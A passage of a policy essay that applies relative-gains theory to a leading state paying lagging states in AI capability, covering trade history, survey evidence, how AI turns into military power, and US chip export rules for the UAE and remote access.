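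This can happen in the simple formula if the leader gains 1 and each of the other four states gains 3. Their average gain is then 3, so the condition is again 1 > 3r, as it was with a single rival. Paying one laggard out of many is thus easier for the leader to accept than paying all of them on the same terms, unless the leader is glad to see some of them grow stronger.

### Spending the gain on arms

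A state that gains less from a deal than its partner can still spend its gain on defense. Morrow (1997) argues in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that realists overlooked this. If the extra arms cost only part of the gain, the state is better off with the trade than without it.

Suppose the partner spends a share m of its gain on its military, and the state has to match this spending one for one to stay as safe as before. The matching costs m × b, so the state comes out ahead as long as

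a > m × b

If a state gains 1 and its partner gains 3, the state can match the partner's added arms spending and still come out ahead as long as the partner spends less than a third of its gain on arms. In ordinary trade the share is usually far lower. Governments spent roughly $1.8 trillion on defence in 2018, or about 2 per cent of world output. If the partner spent 2 per cent of its gain on arms, it would have to gain fifty times as much as the state before matching that spending used up the state's gain.

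Morrow's argument therefore fails only if the partner turns a large fraction of its gain into military power, or if the gains are divided extremely unequally. This condition has the same form as the two-state version of Snidal's condition, with m replacing r. The replacement is useful because researchers can try to estimate m, whereas r was a preference that nobody could observe.

The argument works much better for trade than for AI capability. Trade brings income, which a government can spend on anything, and most of it goes to non-military uses. A payment in AI can be a military tool immediately. If the leader hands over a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and the recipient starts using it for that right away, m is close to 1 and any unequal deal fails the test.

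The leader may also need more than one unit of defence to cancel each unit of attack. If it needs two, the leader in the example is worse off once m passes a sixth. What the leader receives in return may also be hard to spend on defence. A laggard's promise to stop training frontier models makes the leader safer, but it doesn't pay for patching hospital computers, so that money has to come from somewhere else.

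How much of its gain a recipient spends on arms can also depend on its relative wealth. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that trade now and may fight later. Each divides its income among consumption, saving and arms. Arms determine how the two would divide their resources after a conflict, so the poorer country, which has less to lose and more to win, spends a larger share of its income on them. The poorer country also gains more from trade relative to its size. If the gap in initial wealth is wide enough, the richer country does better by not trading, and in the numerical examples it chooses this more often when conflict is more likely.

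This is almost the reverse of Lieshout's claim that states worry less about much weaker partners. The disagreement stems from different assumptions about how likely a weak state is to fight. Garfinkel and colleagues fix the probability of conflict in advance, so a tiny rival is as likely to fight as a near equal. Lieshout is probably closer to the truth for most possible recipients of AI aid.

The model better fits a poor, hostile state that already spends heavily on its army than a poor state that has no quarrel with the leader.

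### Allies, adversaries and a common rival

The political scientist Joanne Gowa's version of the relative-gains argument distinguishes allies from adversaries. Trade makes both sides richer, which frees resources that each can use for its military. Gowa called this a security externality because it affects the whole country, not just the firms that trade. A country therefore becomes less secure when an adversary gains from trade, but more secure when an ally does, because the ally's army is on its side.

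In the formula, this means the weight on a partner's gain can be negative as well as positive. If an ally has a weight of −0.2 and gains 3, a state that gains 1 values the deal at 1 + 0.6r, which increases with how much the state cares about the balance of power.

Members of a coalition that faces a common rival should then find it fairly easy to share AI capability. The United States could give Japan or Britain computing power and count part of their gain as its own. The rival would have to count every member's gain against itself, and might respond by speeding up its own programme.

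The allies also have a stake in what the leader gives the rival. If the United States gave China chips in return for a pause in frontier training, Japan would face a stronger neighbour without receiving anything. It might ask for compensation too, so the United States would have to give more to get the deal.

Unlike wheat or cars, AI know-how and model weights can be copied, so a payment to an ally may also reach a rival. If a payment worth 3 to an ally were certain to reach a rival that carries 60 per cent of the leader's weight, the leader would lose 1.8r, the same as if it had paid the rival directly. With a one-in-three chance of a leak, the expected loss is 0.6r, which a leader that gains 1 can accept at any r. Gowa's argument therefore supports sharing with allies only as far as they can protect what they receive.

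Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the argument in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between major powers over eighty years starting in 1905. They found that allies traded considerably more with each other than other pairs of states, and that the effect was stronger when two superpowers dominated the system. That makes sense if alliances are more reliable in such a system, because a state can then be more confident that its ally will still be an ally by the time the ally has turned its gains into weapons.

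Later findings are less clear. Poliscidata's *Contrasting Theories* summarises a study of trade between major powers from 1907 to 1990. The study tested how political factors affect trade beyond what a gravity model predicts from the size of two economies and the distance between them. Trade was higher between democracies and between states with similar interests, but alliances did not have the expected effect. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, also describes the earlier results as inconsistent, and tries to explain them by what the allies have promised each other. A state that has promised to fight for a partner has much more reason to welcome that partner's strength than a state that has promised to stay neutral.

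This evidence covers total trade, most of which private firms carry out without considering its military effects. Governments would decide on payments in AI capability case by case, with military advice, so alliances could well matter more for these payments than for trade in general. But allies can still worry about relative gains, as the United States and Japan did in their dispute over a fighter plane.

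### The FS-X: military technology for an ally

In the 1980s Japan was a close American ally and also the economic competitor many Americans feared most. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines how Washington responded in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote his conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policymaking.

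The aircraft was the FS-X, which Japan had decided to develop by itself as its first world-class fighter since the Second World War. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history written for the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with scores of American officials and many Japanese ones. In the summer of 1985 senior American officials began urging Japan to work with the United States on a modified version of an existing American fighter instead.

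The Pentagon wanted Japan to have aircraft that could operate alongside American ones, and it didn't want Japan to spend scarce defence money reinventing them. It also wanted to prevent an independent Japanese arms industry, which could have supported a more independent foreign policy. The United States therefore offered an ally technology partly to stop it from building its own, and a leader in AI might do something similar.

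Japan gave way after several years of difficult talks and agreed to work from the F-16. When the agreement reached Congress in early 1989, critics called it a "giveaway" of aerospace technology to America's toughest economic rival. They thought Japan would use the F-16's technology to build airliners and take the market from Boeing; few of them were afraid of the Japanese air force. The Bush administration went back to Tokyo for further assurances, which caused much anger there. Congress then passed a resolution with more conditions, Bush vetoed it, and an attempt to override the veto failed. Development began in April 1990, almost five years after the talks had started.

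The restrictions gave Japanese engineers a reason to develop whatever was withheld, which their supporters did not intend. The Pentagon was trying to keep Japan from developing its own technology by handing over the F-16's technical data, while Congress and the Department of Commerce were trying to hold the data back. Japan decided to write its own flight-control software and moved to its own design for the wing. When the United States later took a hard line on letting Japanese firms make American components under licence, Japan developed more of the components itself.

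The project was supposed to lightly modify the F-16, but in Lorell's judgement it produced a virtually new Japanese fighter. Congress had worried that it would help Japan's commercial aircraft industry, but it did little for that industry. It did much more for Japan's ability to develop military aircraft, which the Pentagon had hoped to prevent. Lorell blames this partly on American officials who underestimated what Japanese engineers could already do.

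Japan had been planning to build an advanced fighter anyway, so the transfer gave it much less than the critics in Congress supposed. A leader in AI could likewise overestimate how much a transfer would give a laggard that has good engineers and its own programme. The overestimate would be smaller for a laggard that couldn't build a frontier model without help.

The case also counts against a simple reading of Gowa. Congress resisted a gain to an ally in 1989, when the Soviet threat that held the alliance together was fading. Technology companies in a leading state might object in the same way if their government gave model weights or training methods to an ally's AI industry, whatever the allied armies thought.

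### Were they afraid of war or of losing business?

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argues that studies claiming to have found states seeking relative gains exaggerate their case because they fail to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to protect its prosperity. A government may restrict technology transfers to Japan because it fears Japanese power, or because it wants its own firms to earn the profits, which is a concern for absolute gains.

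Much of the FS-X debate in Congress fits the second description. The Pentagon wanted to keep Japan from becoming more independent, which fits the first better, though nobody there expected a war with Japan either. The FS-X case is therefore good evidence that a government can fight hard with an ally over the division of gains, but weak evidence that it did so out of fear for its security.

Liberman studies Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. He concludes that relative economic gains matter little in a multipolar world, one with several great powers. Alliances shift in such a world, so a state can't be sure that cutting off trade with a particular partner will make it safer. Cutting off trade can also make a rival more hostile.

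By 1912 Britain was openly preparing for a possible war with Germany, yet trade between the two countries had nearly doubled since 1900 and grew by 10 per cent between 1912 and 1913, according to figures that Garfinkel and colleagues take from Liberman. Stopping the trade would have hurt both countries. British shipyards used German sheet metal, and the British army bought German optical equipment and the khaki dye for its uniforms.

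Japan's dependence in the late 1930s was more one-sided. It imported 90 per cent of its petroleum, and 66 per cent of those imports came from the United States, so about three-fifths of its oil was American. The United States restricted trade in stages, believing this would hold Japan back. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore read this as a case of a state cutting off a dependent rival. Liberman can point out that the trade went on for years, and that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the 1941 oil embargo.

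Advanced AI chips look more like Japan's oil than Britain's sheet metal, because a rival cannot easily replace the American and allied supply. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, which has lost American companies revenue. The controls pass Liberman's test better than the FS-X does, because a government that only wanted its chipmakers to prosper would have let them sell. Liberman predicted in 1996 that security worries about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, and this has held up reasonably well for most goods but not for AI chips.

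Even open war does not always stop trade between enemies. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examines seven pairs of states since 1870 and finds that in most cases war did not significantly affect their trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary drop. *Trade in War* explains this by arguing that a state at war has reason to ban goods that its enemy can turn into military power before the war ends, and to keep selling those that take longer, especially if they bring in a lot of money. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* adds that states ban more goods when they expect a longer war, because the enemy then has more time to use its gains.

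Timing could make a leading state reluctant to pay a lagging one in AI capability. If the two expect to be rivals for decades, their situation resembles a very long war, in which almost any gain has time to become military power. If they expect a crisis within two years, the leader can worry less about training the laggard's engineers, who will take longer than that to matter, but it still has reason to worry about providing a finished model that the laggard can use at once.

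### What voters think of unequal gains

Governments also have to win support at home for their agreements, and several experiments have tested whether ordinary people mind unequal gains. David Rousseau (2002) asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small economic gains to the United States and large ones to another country. He assigned the other country at random. Support was higher when it was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

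Japan, an ally, did worse than Russia, which suggests that respondents were thinking about economic competition rather than who might attack them. But everyone in the experiment read about the same unequal gains, so it shows how people feel about the partner but can't show how much the inequality itself matters.

In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans online. One group read about a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would benefit citizens of both the United States and another country, either China or an unnamed "Country X". Half of this group also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more. All respondents then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

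Average support for trade with China fell from 4.40 to 3.69 when people learned that the Chinese would gain more. With Country X, it fell from 4.89 to 4.59, a drop that might be due to chance (p = 0.08). So people seem to mind unequal gains, at least with a rival, but not enough to turn against the deal, since average support for trade with China stayed above the midpoint of 3.

They may mind it more with a rival than with a stranger, but this is uncertain. The drop is 0.42 larger with a rival, and the paper's test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference. The difference is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2.

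A second group read about proposed import limits that would help Americans and hurt the foreigners. Support fell when people learned that the foreigners would lose more than Americans gained, from 3.38 to 2.58 for Country X and from 3.39 to 2.82 for China. If people simply wanted their country to pull ahead, support would have risen. Even during a trade war, Americans were reluctant to do great harm to Chinese citizens for a small benefit to themselves.

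An earlier experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) found no overall effect of telling Americans whether a trade partner would gain or lose jobs. Yeung and Quek suggest that respondents' dislike of falling behind and their dislike of hurting people may have cancelled each other out. Another experiment, by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001), used twelve scenarios and found the most support for trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a country that was both rich and an enemy.

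These results probably carry over best to payments that people see as ordinary benefits, such as cheap access to a medical model. A voter who would accept larger gains for Chinese consumers might feel very differently about larger gains for the Chinese army, and none of the experiments tested this. Respondents in the second half of Yeung and Quek's survey also sympathized with people who would be actively harmed. A leading state that refuses to share its chips leaves the lagging state's citizens where they were, so its voters may not feel that refusing hurts anyone.

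## How does AI capability become military power?

The relative-gains argument depends on the conversion rate, which is the amount of military power a lagging state gets from each unit of AI capability it receives. The rate is high for a model that can break into computer networks and low for one that marks school essays. It also depends on the recipient, because most military uses of AI need trained people, data or factories as well.

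*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives reasons to expect AI capability to become military power slowly. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such technologies keep improving and have uses almost everywhere, but their benefits come only after people have changed other things to suit them. Factories that just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, and American electrification sped up only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy also could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

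Narrower inventions can spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A lagging state might adopt the AI it receives as payment slowly, as with electricity, or faster, as with submarines, depending on whether it gets a broad capability or a finished tool for one job.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are probably the fastest route, because the weapon is software and needs no factory. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty other organisations, so they could secure their own systems.

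A laggard with the same access could repair its own networks or search for ways into someone else's. To attack, it would also need people who know the target's systems and can keep a break-in secret until it is useful. A state with an experienced cyber force might be ready within weeks, but a state without one would have to train one first.

Cyber defence takes longer than attack because someone has to install each repair on every vulnerable machine. Chatham House expects cyber defence to take years to catch up with AI threats. A model that a leading state provides for defence could therefore improve the recipient's ability to attack before it improves the recipient's defences. Cyber weapons are also hard to aim. In 2017 a hacking group's self-spreading program infected more than 200,000 systems around the world and accidentally disrupted hospitals across England.

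### The RSA records of September 2026

Code-breaking offers a well-documented case of ordinary commercial AI turning into a capability that intelligence services want. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a very large one. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record before September 2026 dated from 2020, when a team factored an 829-bit number after several months of work on thousands of computers, according to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

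On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. Cognition's AI coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves, helped with the programming. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the computing cost about $414,000 and the main calculation took about two weeks.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke that record with an 896-bit number, which he says he factored with Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) reports that he used idle graphics chips. The job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026). That is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running for the full ten days.

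Both records relied on skilled programming rather than a new mathematical attack. The agents supplied that programming, which had been scarce, and their users supplied the chips and knew what to ask for. A leading state that gives a lagging state a good coding model for its tax office is also giving it this kind of help with code-breaking, whatever uses the contract allows.

The immediate military value of AI-assisted attacks on RSA encryption is limited. Most modern systems use 2048-bit keys, which remain out of reach because breaking a key gets much harder as its length increases. Older 1024-bit keys are more exposed. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper. A large intelligence agency may well have been able to afford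 such attacks already, so cheaper ones would help smaller states more.

To use a code-breaking advance, the recipient also needs encrypted messages to decrypt. Eisele points out that anyone who saves an encrypted file today can read it years later if they obtain the key. A state with an archive of intercepted messages could therefore use the advance at once, but a state without an archive would have to start collecting messages, and its targets might have changed their keys by then.

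AI can also look for new weaknesses in encryption methods. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a standard cipher, and in candidate methods meant to resist quantum computers. These findings did not compromise any system in use, but a new mathematical attack could be far more valuable to an intelligence service than a more efficient version of an old one.

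### Intelligence analysis and new weapons

Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that armed forces already adapt commercial language models for rapid intelligence analysis, command and targeting. A model can sort satellite images far faster than human analysts, but the state needs its own satellites or an ally that shares images. It also needs secure networks and officers who will act on the results. A well-equipped military could probably have such a system working within months. Changing how its commanders make decisions may take years, as it did when navies adopted radio.

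Access to the most advanced language models may matter less for military power than it seems. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the most consequential military systems are built for specific tasks, such as recognising targets, combining data from several sensors and assessing damage after a strike. If that is right, a lagging state can become considerably more dangerous without a frontier model, and withholding one gives the leader less protection than it expects. A general model could still help the lagging state's engineers write the specialised software, much as coding agents helped with the RSA records.

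AI may speed up weapons design, but the recipient still needs materials, test sites and factories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the sceptical view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics limits how quickly AI could help produce them. A lagging state might therefore get a better drone design within months but wait years for enough drones to change the outcome of a war.

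War can shorten the time it takes to turn AI capability into military power. Ukraine has made extensive use of cheap, disposable drones and commercial technology such as the Starlink satellite network. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how fighting there has closed much of the gap between a prototype and a weapon that demonstrably works. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea also trade battlefield lessons and develop systems together. A leading state deciding whether to pay one of these states in AI capability would have to consider what the others would learn and how soon one of them could test it in combat.

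### The slow route through the economy

AI can also strengthen a military indirectly, by making the whole economy more productive. Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces get the most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of the engineers, suppliers and experience are there.

Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before the First World War. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts, which stopped arriving when war broke out. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

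Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was simply backward in everything. Russia had eighteen submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones, although its civilian shipbuilding industry was weak. This makes the lack of an electrical industry a more convincing explanation, though it is still one historical case.

If AI follows the same pattern, which kind of payment is most worrying depends on who receives it. A poor state with few engineers would gain little military strength from general training methods, but it might gain a lot from a finished tool that needs little support. A large industrial rival such as China could do far more with the methods, because it has the companies to apply them throughout its economy and armed forces.

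Economic growth from AI adds to military budgets slowly. Suppose AI raises a lagging state's output by 5 per cent over ten years. If the state keeps spending 2 per cent of its output on defence, the extra military spending is only 0.1 per cent of its original output. The threat grows if the state raises that percentage in a crisis, because a larger economy gives it more resources to divert to defence.

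### Faster AI research

A coding model can also help a lagging state build its next model, which may then speed up every other route to military power. To benefit, the state needs researchers and enough compute to run their experiments.

Suppose a laggard is twelve months behind the leader, and a shared model lets it do fifteen months' worth of research each year. If the leader's pace doesn't change, the laggard closes three months of the gap each year and catches up in four years. The speed-up would be smaller if the laggard were short of chips rather than programmers, because it would have to test the extra ideas on the same machines.

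Estimates of the military value of AI capability differ enormously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that sufficiently advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets it dominate all the others. It quotes the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI starts improving itself very quickly. On this view, a payment in AI capability that looks minor today could determine which state dominates.

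*Against racing to AGI* replies that a state with advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Moving from far behind to slightly behind would therefore be extremely valuable to a laggard, because it would protect the laggard from domination. A leader that hoped to dominate would refuse to help a laggard close the gap that far, but one that mainly wanted to avoid a dangerous race might agree, provided the laggard could not use the help to overtake it.

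### What the recipient could soon have anyway

A payment in AI capability shifts the balance of power only to the extent that it exceeds what the recipient could soon buy, copy or build. If a leader gives a laggard a model six months before the laggard would have had an equally good one, the laggard gains six months, however impressive the model is.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula for the release of AI models. Suppose a model gives its user a capability worth q, and a state without the model has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If λ is the rate at which it does so, the chance that it still has no substitute after y years is e^(−λy). Releasing the model therefore adds, on average,

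q × e^(−λy)

Commey assumes a baseline λ of 0.95 per year for a sophisticated adversary, which means an average wait of just over a year. If q is 10, the model adds about 3.9 after one year, 1.5 after two and 0.6 after three.

The rate λ combines every way the state can get a substitute, including its own research, theft, foreign releases and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the leader closes some of these routes and halves λ, the payment adds 6.2 after one year instead of 3.9. Stricter controls therefore make a payment more valuable to the laggard but more dangerous for the leader to give.

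The recipient may also need time to put a payment to use. If it needs two years to retrain its forces around a new model but would have had a working substitute within one year, the payment adds nothing.

A substitute for a leading model can be good enough for one task and poor at another. *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) presented a coding model that Cognition had made by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition's model scored 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode, a test of programming work, against 50.9 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, another test for AI agents, it scored 27.3 per cent against Fable 5.1's 55.8 per cent. A lagging state that could match Cognition's work would gain very little from Fable 5.1 on the first kind of task and a great deal on the second.

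The policy writer Anton Leicht judges that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are usually a generation behind the frontier. A one-off transfer of today's best model therefore loses much of its effect within a generation. Access to each new model as it is released instead keeps the recipient ahead of what it could get elsewhere for as long as the deal lasts.

A capability that adds little to military power may still be a poor payment. A laggard won't give up its own programme for a model it expects to be able to download soon anyway. The leader has to offer something the laggard values for non-military reasons, such as lower hospital costs.

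### Five properties for comparing payments

The conversion rate is one of five properties that determine how risky a payment is for the leader. It should include how long conversion takes, because slow conversion gives the leader time to respond.

Another factor is whether the good is rivalrous, meaning that the giver no longer has it after giving it away. Money and chips are rivalrous, so transferring them weakens the leader and strengthens the lagging state. Know-how is not rivalrous, because the leader's engineers still know what they have taught.

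A revocable payment is one the leader can stop or withdraw after the deal is made. Commey notes that a provider can end access to a model on its own machines but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Ending access works quickly because, as Leicht observes, a country cannot stockpile AI capability. But the country can keep what it has made with the model, such as a weapon design or a list of flaws in a rival's networks.

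It also matters whether the leader can observe how the recipient uses the payment. The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests. For chips in another country, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a built-in processor that would let outsiders verify claims about how each chip has been used. Even full records can be hard to interpret, since a request to speed up software on graphics chips looks much the same whether the software forecasts the weather or breaks codes.

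The last property is whether the recipient can copy the payment or pass it on. A chip can be in only one place at a time, but a lagging state can send copies of model weights to any number of friendly states and keep the original.

These properties affect one another. Monitoring helps much more when a payment is revocable, because a leader that discovers misuse can stop it. If the laggard already has the weights, the leader can only protest or retaliate. A payment that is easy to copy is also hard to revoke, since the leader would have to find every copy.

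### When know-how costs the payer less than money

We can use Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), where k is the leader's sensitivity to the gap in gains, to compare how much utility the leader loses from payments that differ in rivalry and conversion rate. Suppose the leader wants to transfer something worth t to the laggard.

If it pays in money, it loses t and the laggard gains t, so V = −t and W = t. The change in the leader's utility is

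−t − k(t + t) = −(1 + 2k)t

The leader therefore loses (1 + 2k)t by making the payment. The gap narrows by 2t because the leader falls by t and the laggard rises by t.

If the leader pays in know-how and loses nothing by sharing it, then V = 0 and W = t, so the change is only −kt.

Grieco used k to describe the relationship between two states, but here it also depends on the form of payment. This fits Powell's argument that a leading state worries about a gap in gains because of what the other state could do with it. k should therefore be higher for know-how that quickly becomes military power than for money the laggard will mostly spend on other things.

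Suppose t is 10 and k is 0.2 for money. The leader then loses (1 + 0.4) × 10 = 14 if it pays in money, and 10k if it pays in know-how. Know-how is therefore the larger loss only if its k exceeds 1.4, seven times the k for money. That k might well exceed 1.4 if the leader were teaching a close rival to train frontier models, but probably not if it were teaching a distant ally to run hospital software.

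In practice the leader may lose something by sharing know-how, such as export sales. If it loses a fraction s of the value transferred, the cost becomes

(s + k(1 + s))t

When s is 0.3, paying in know-how is worse for the leader than paying in money once the know-how's k exceeds about 0.85. The leader's companies may therefore influence the choice as much as its generals do.

The risk of a leak can also change which payment the leader prefers. Suppose the leader pays a trusted ally, so that k is 0.2 for both money and know-how. The money still costs 14 and the know-how only 2. But if the know-how leaked to a rival for which k is 1.5, that would add 15 to the cost. The leader would then prefer to pay in know-how unless it thought the chance of a leak was above 80 per cent. If k for the rival were 3, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

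## Can computing power be shared without arming the recipient?

Chips are a safer payment than know-how because they sit in one building and slowly become obsolete. But the same chips that help a hospital study proteins can also train a model that breaks into networks. So how much a payment in compute strengthens the recipient depends largely on who controls the chips after the deal.

The effect of sharing compute also depends on how much each side already has. If the United States moved five percentage points of the world's AI compute to the European Union, its own share would fall from 75 to 70 per cent and Europe's would double from 5 to 10 per cent. If it moved the same amount to China instead, it would go from having five times as much compute as China to having 3.5 times as much. In practice the chips would come from new production, but while factories cannot meet demand, sending chips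 abroad leaves fewer for American companies.

A leading state can share computing power in four main ways. It can sell the chips, have its own companies build and run a data centre in the recipient's country, rent out capacity over the internet, or supply machines that run only the models it has approved. Nobody yet makes hardware that could enforce that last restriction against a determined state.

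| | Selling chips | Data centre run by the provider | Renting capacity | Machines limited to approved models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to military power | Fast if the recipient has engineers | Slower, because the operator screens users | Fast if the recipient has engineers | Limited to what the approved models can do |
| Rivalry | Leader loses the chips for good | Leader's companies own the chips, but local users take up capacity | Leader loses capacity during the lease | Leader loses the chips |
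| Revocability | Leader can only withhold replacements | High, unless the host seizes the building | High, but the customer keeps what it has trained | Depends on who controls software updates |
| Observability | Very low | Fairly high | Leader sees who pays and how much they use, but less of what they run | Whatever the hardware can verify |
| Passing it on | Resale, smuggling or renting out | Serving customers in third countries | Resellers and front companies | Difficult if the hardware resists tampering |

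### Selling chips to a rival

The United States has been willing to consider outright sales even to China. Until January 2026, its officials reviewed licence applications for advanced AI chips with a presumption of denial. Since then they have reviewed applications for some chips case by case, including Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than its Blackwell chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and guard against unsuitable customers and remote users.

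The supply condition addresses rivalry and the customer checks address resale, but neither does much to stop a lawful Chinese buyer from training a stronger model.

Sold chips are also hard to take back. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing requirements. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese companies had then bought Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these American export controls, clarified that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. But its guidance (BIS, 2026) let data centres that had acted in good faith keep using the chips they already had.

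Sold chips fall behind newer ones, which partly achieves what revoking them would. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a chip sold today will be half as fast as a new one after two years and a quarter as fast after four. A single sale therefore helps a lagging state much less than a promise of new chips every year.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The best-documented payment in compute so far is from the United States to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the two governments announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners.

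If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, one gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips. The first 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 chips at that rate, should start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

On 10 July 2026 the United States went further and let certain recipients in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption covers only recipients on an official list (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). These include Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and the local subsidiaries of large American technology companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) mentions Amazon, Apple and xAI among these companies.

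The list also includes two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define. Meeting the condition would make the campus more like a data centre run by the provider, at least formally, but the chips would still be in the UAE.

Because the list includes the armed forces, the United States is knowingly strengthening the recipient's military. The rule also lifts restrictions on support for Emirati drones. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change partly by citing the UAE's help with Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. This fits Gowa's argument that a state becomes safer when its allies grow stronger.

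The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match the project with investment in American AI infrastructure. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for its new concession. The UAE had already promised the investment in 2025 and had already helped against Iran.

Critics worry more about China than about the UAE. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that they fear G42 could rent the computing power to Beijing. G42 intends to serve foreign customers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export.

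The exemption does not cover every use of the chips. Morgan Lewis points out that companies on the list must still obey the American rules on prohibited users and uses. In November the United States extended those rules to cover large-scale service to Chinese companies, so chips for a G42 data centre that provided such service would need a licence again.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other partners, in the Gulf and elsewhere. President Trump also created a broader scheme, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order on 23 July 2025. It supports "full-stack" packages of chips and the software and models that run on them, though exporters must still follow the export controls. A country that buys a full package depends on American suppliers for more than chips, which gives the United States more ways to enforce its terms.

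### Renting, and the rule of 19 November 2026

For years Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet did not count as an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

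A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to computing power. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a company's parent is based in one of those countries.

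The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

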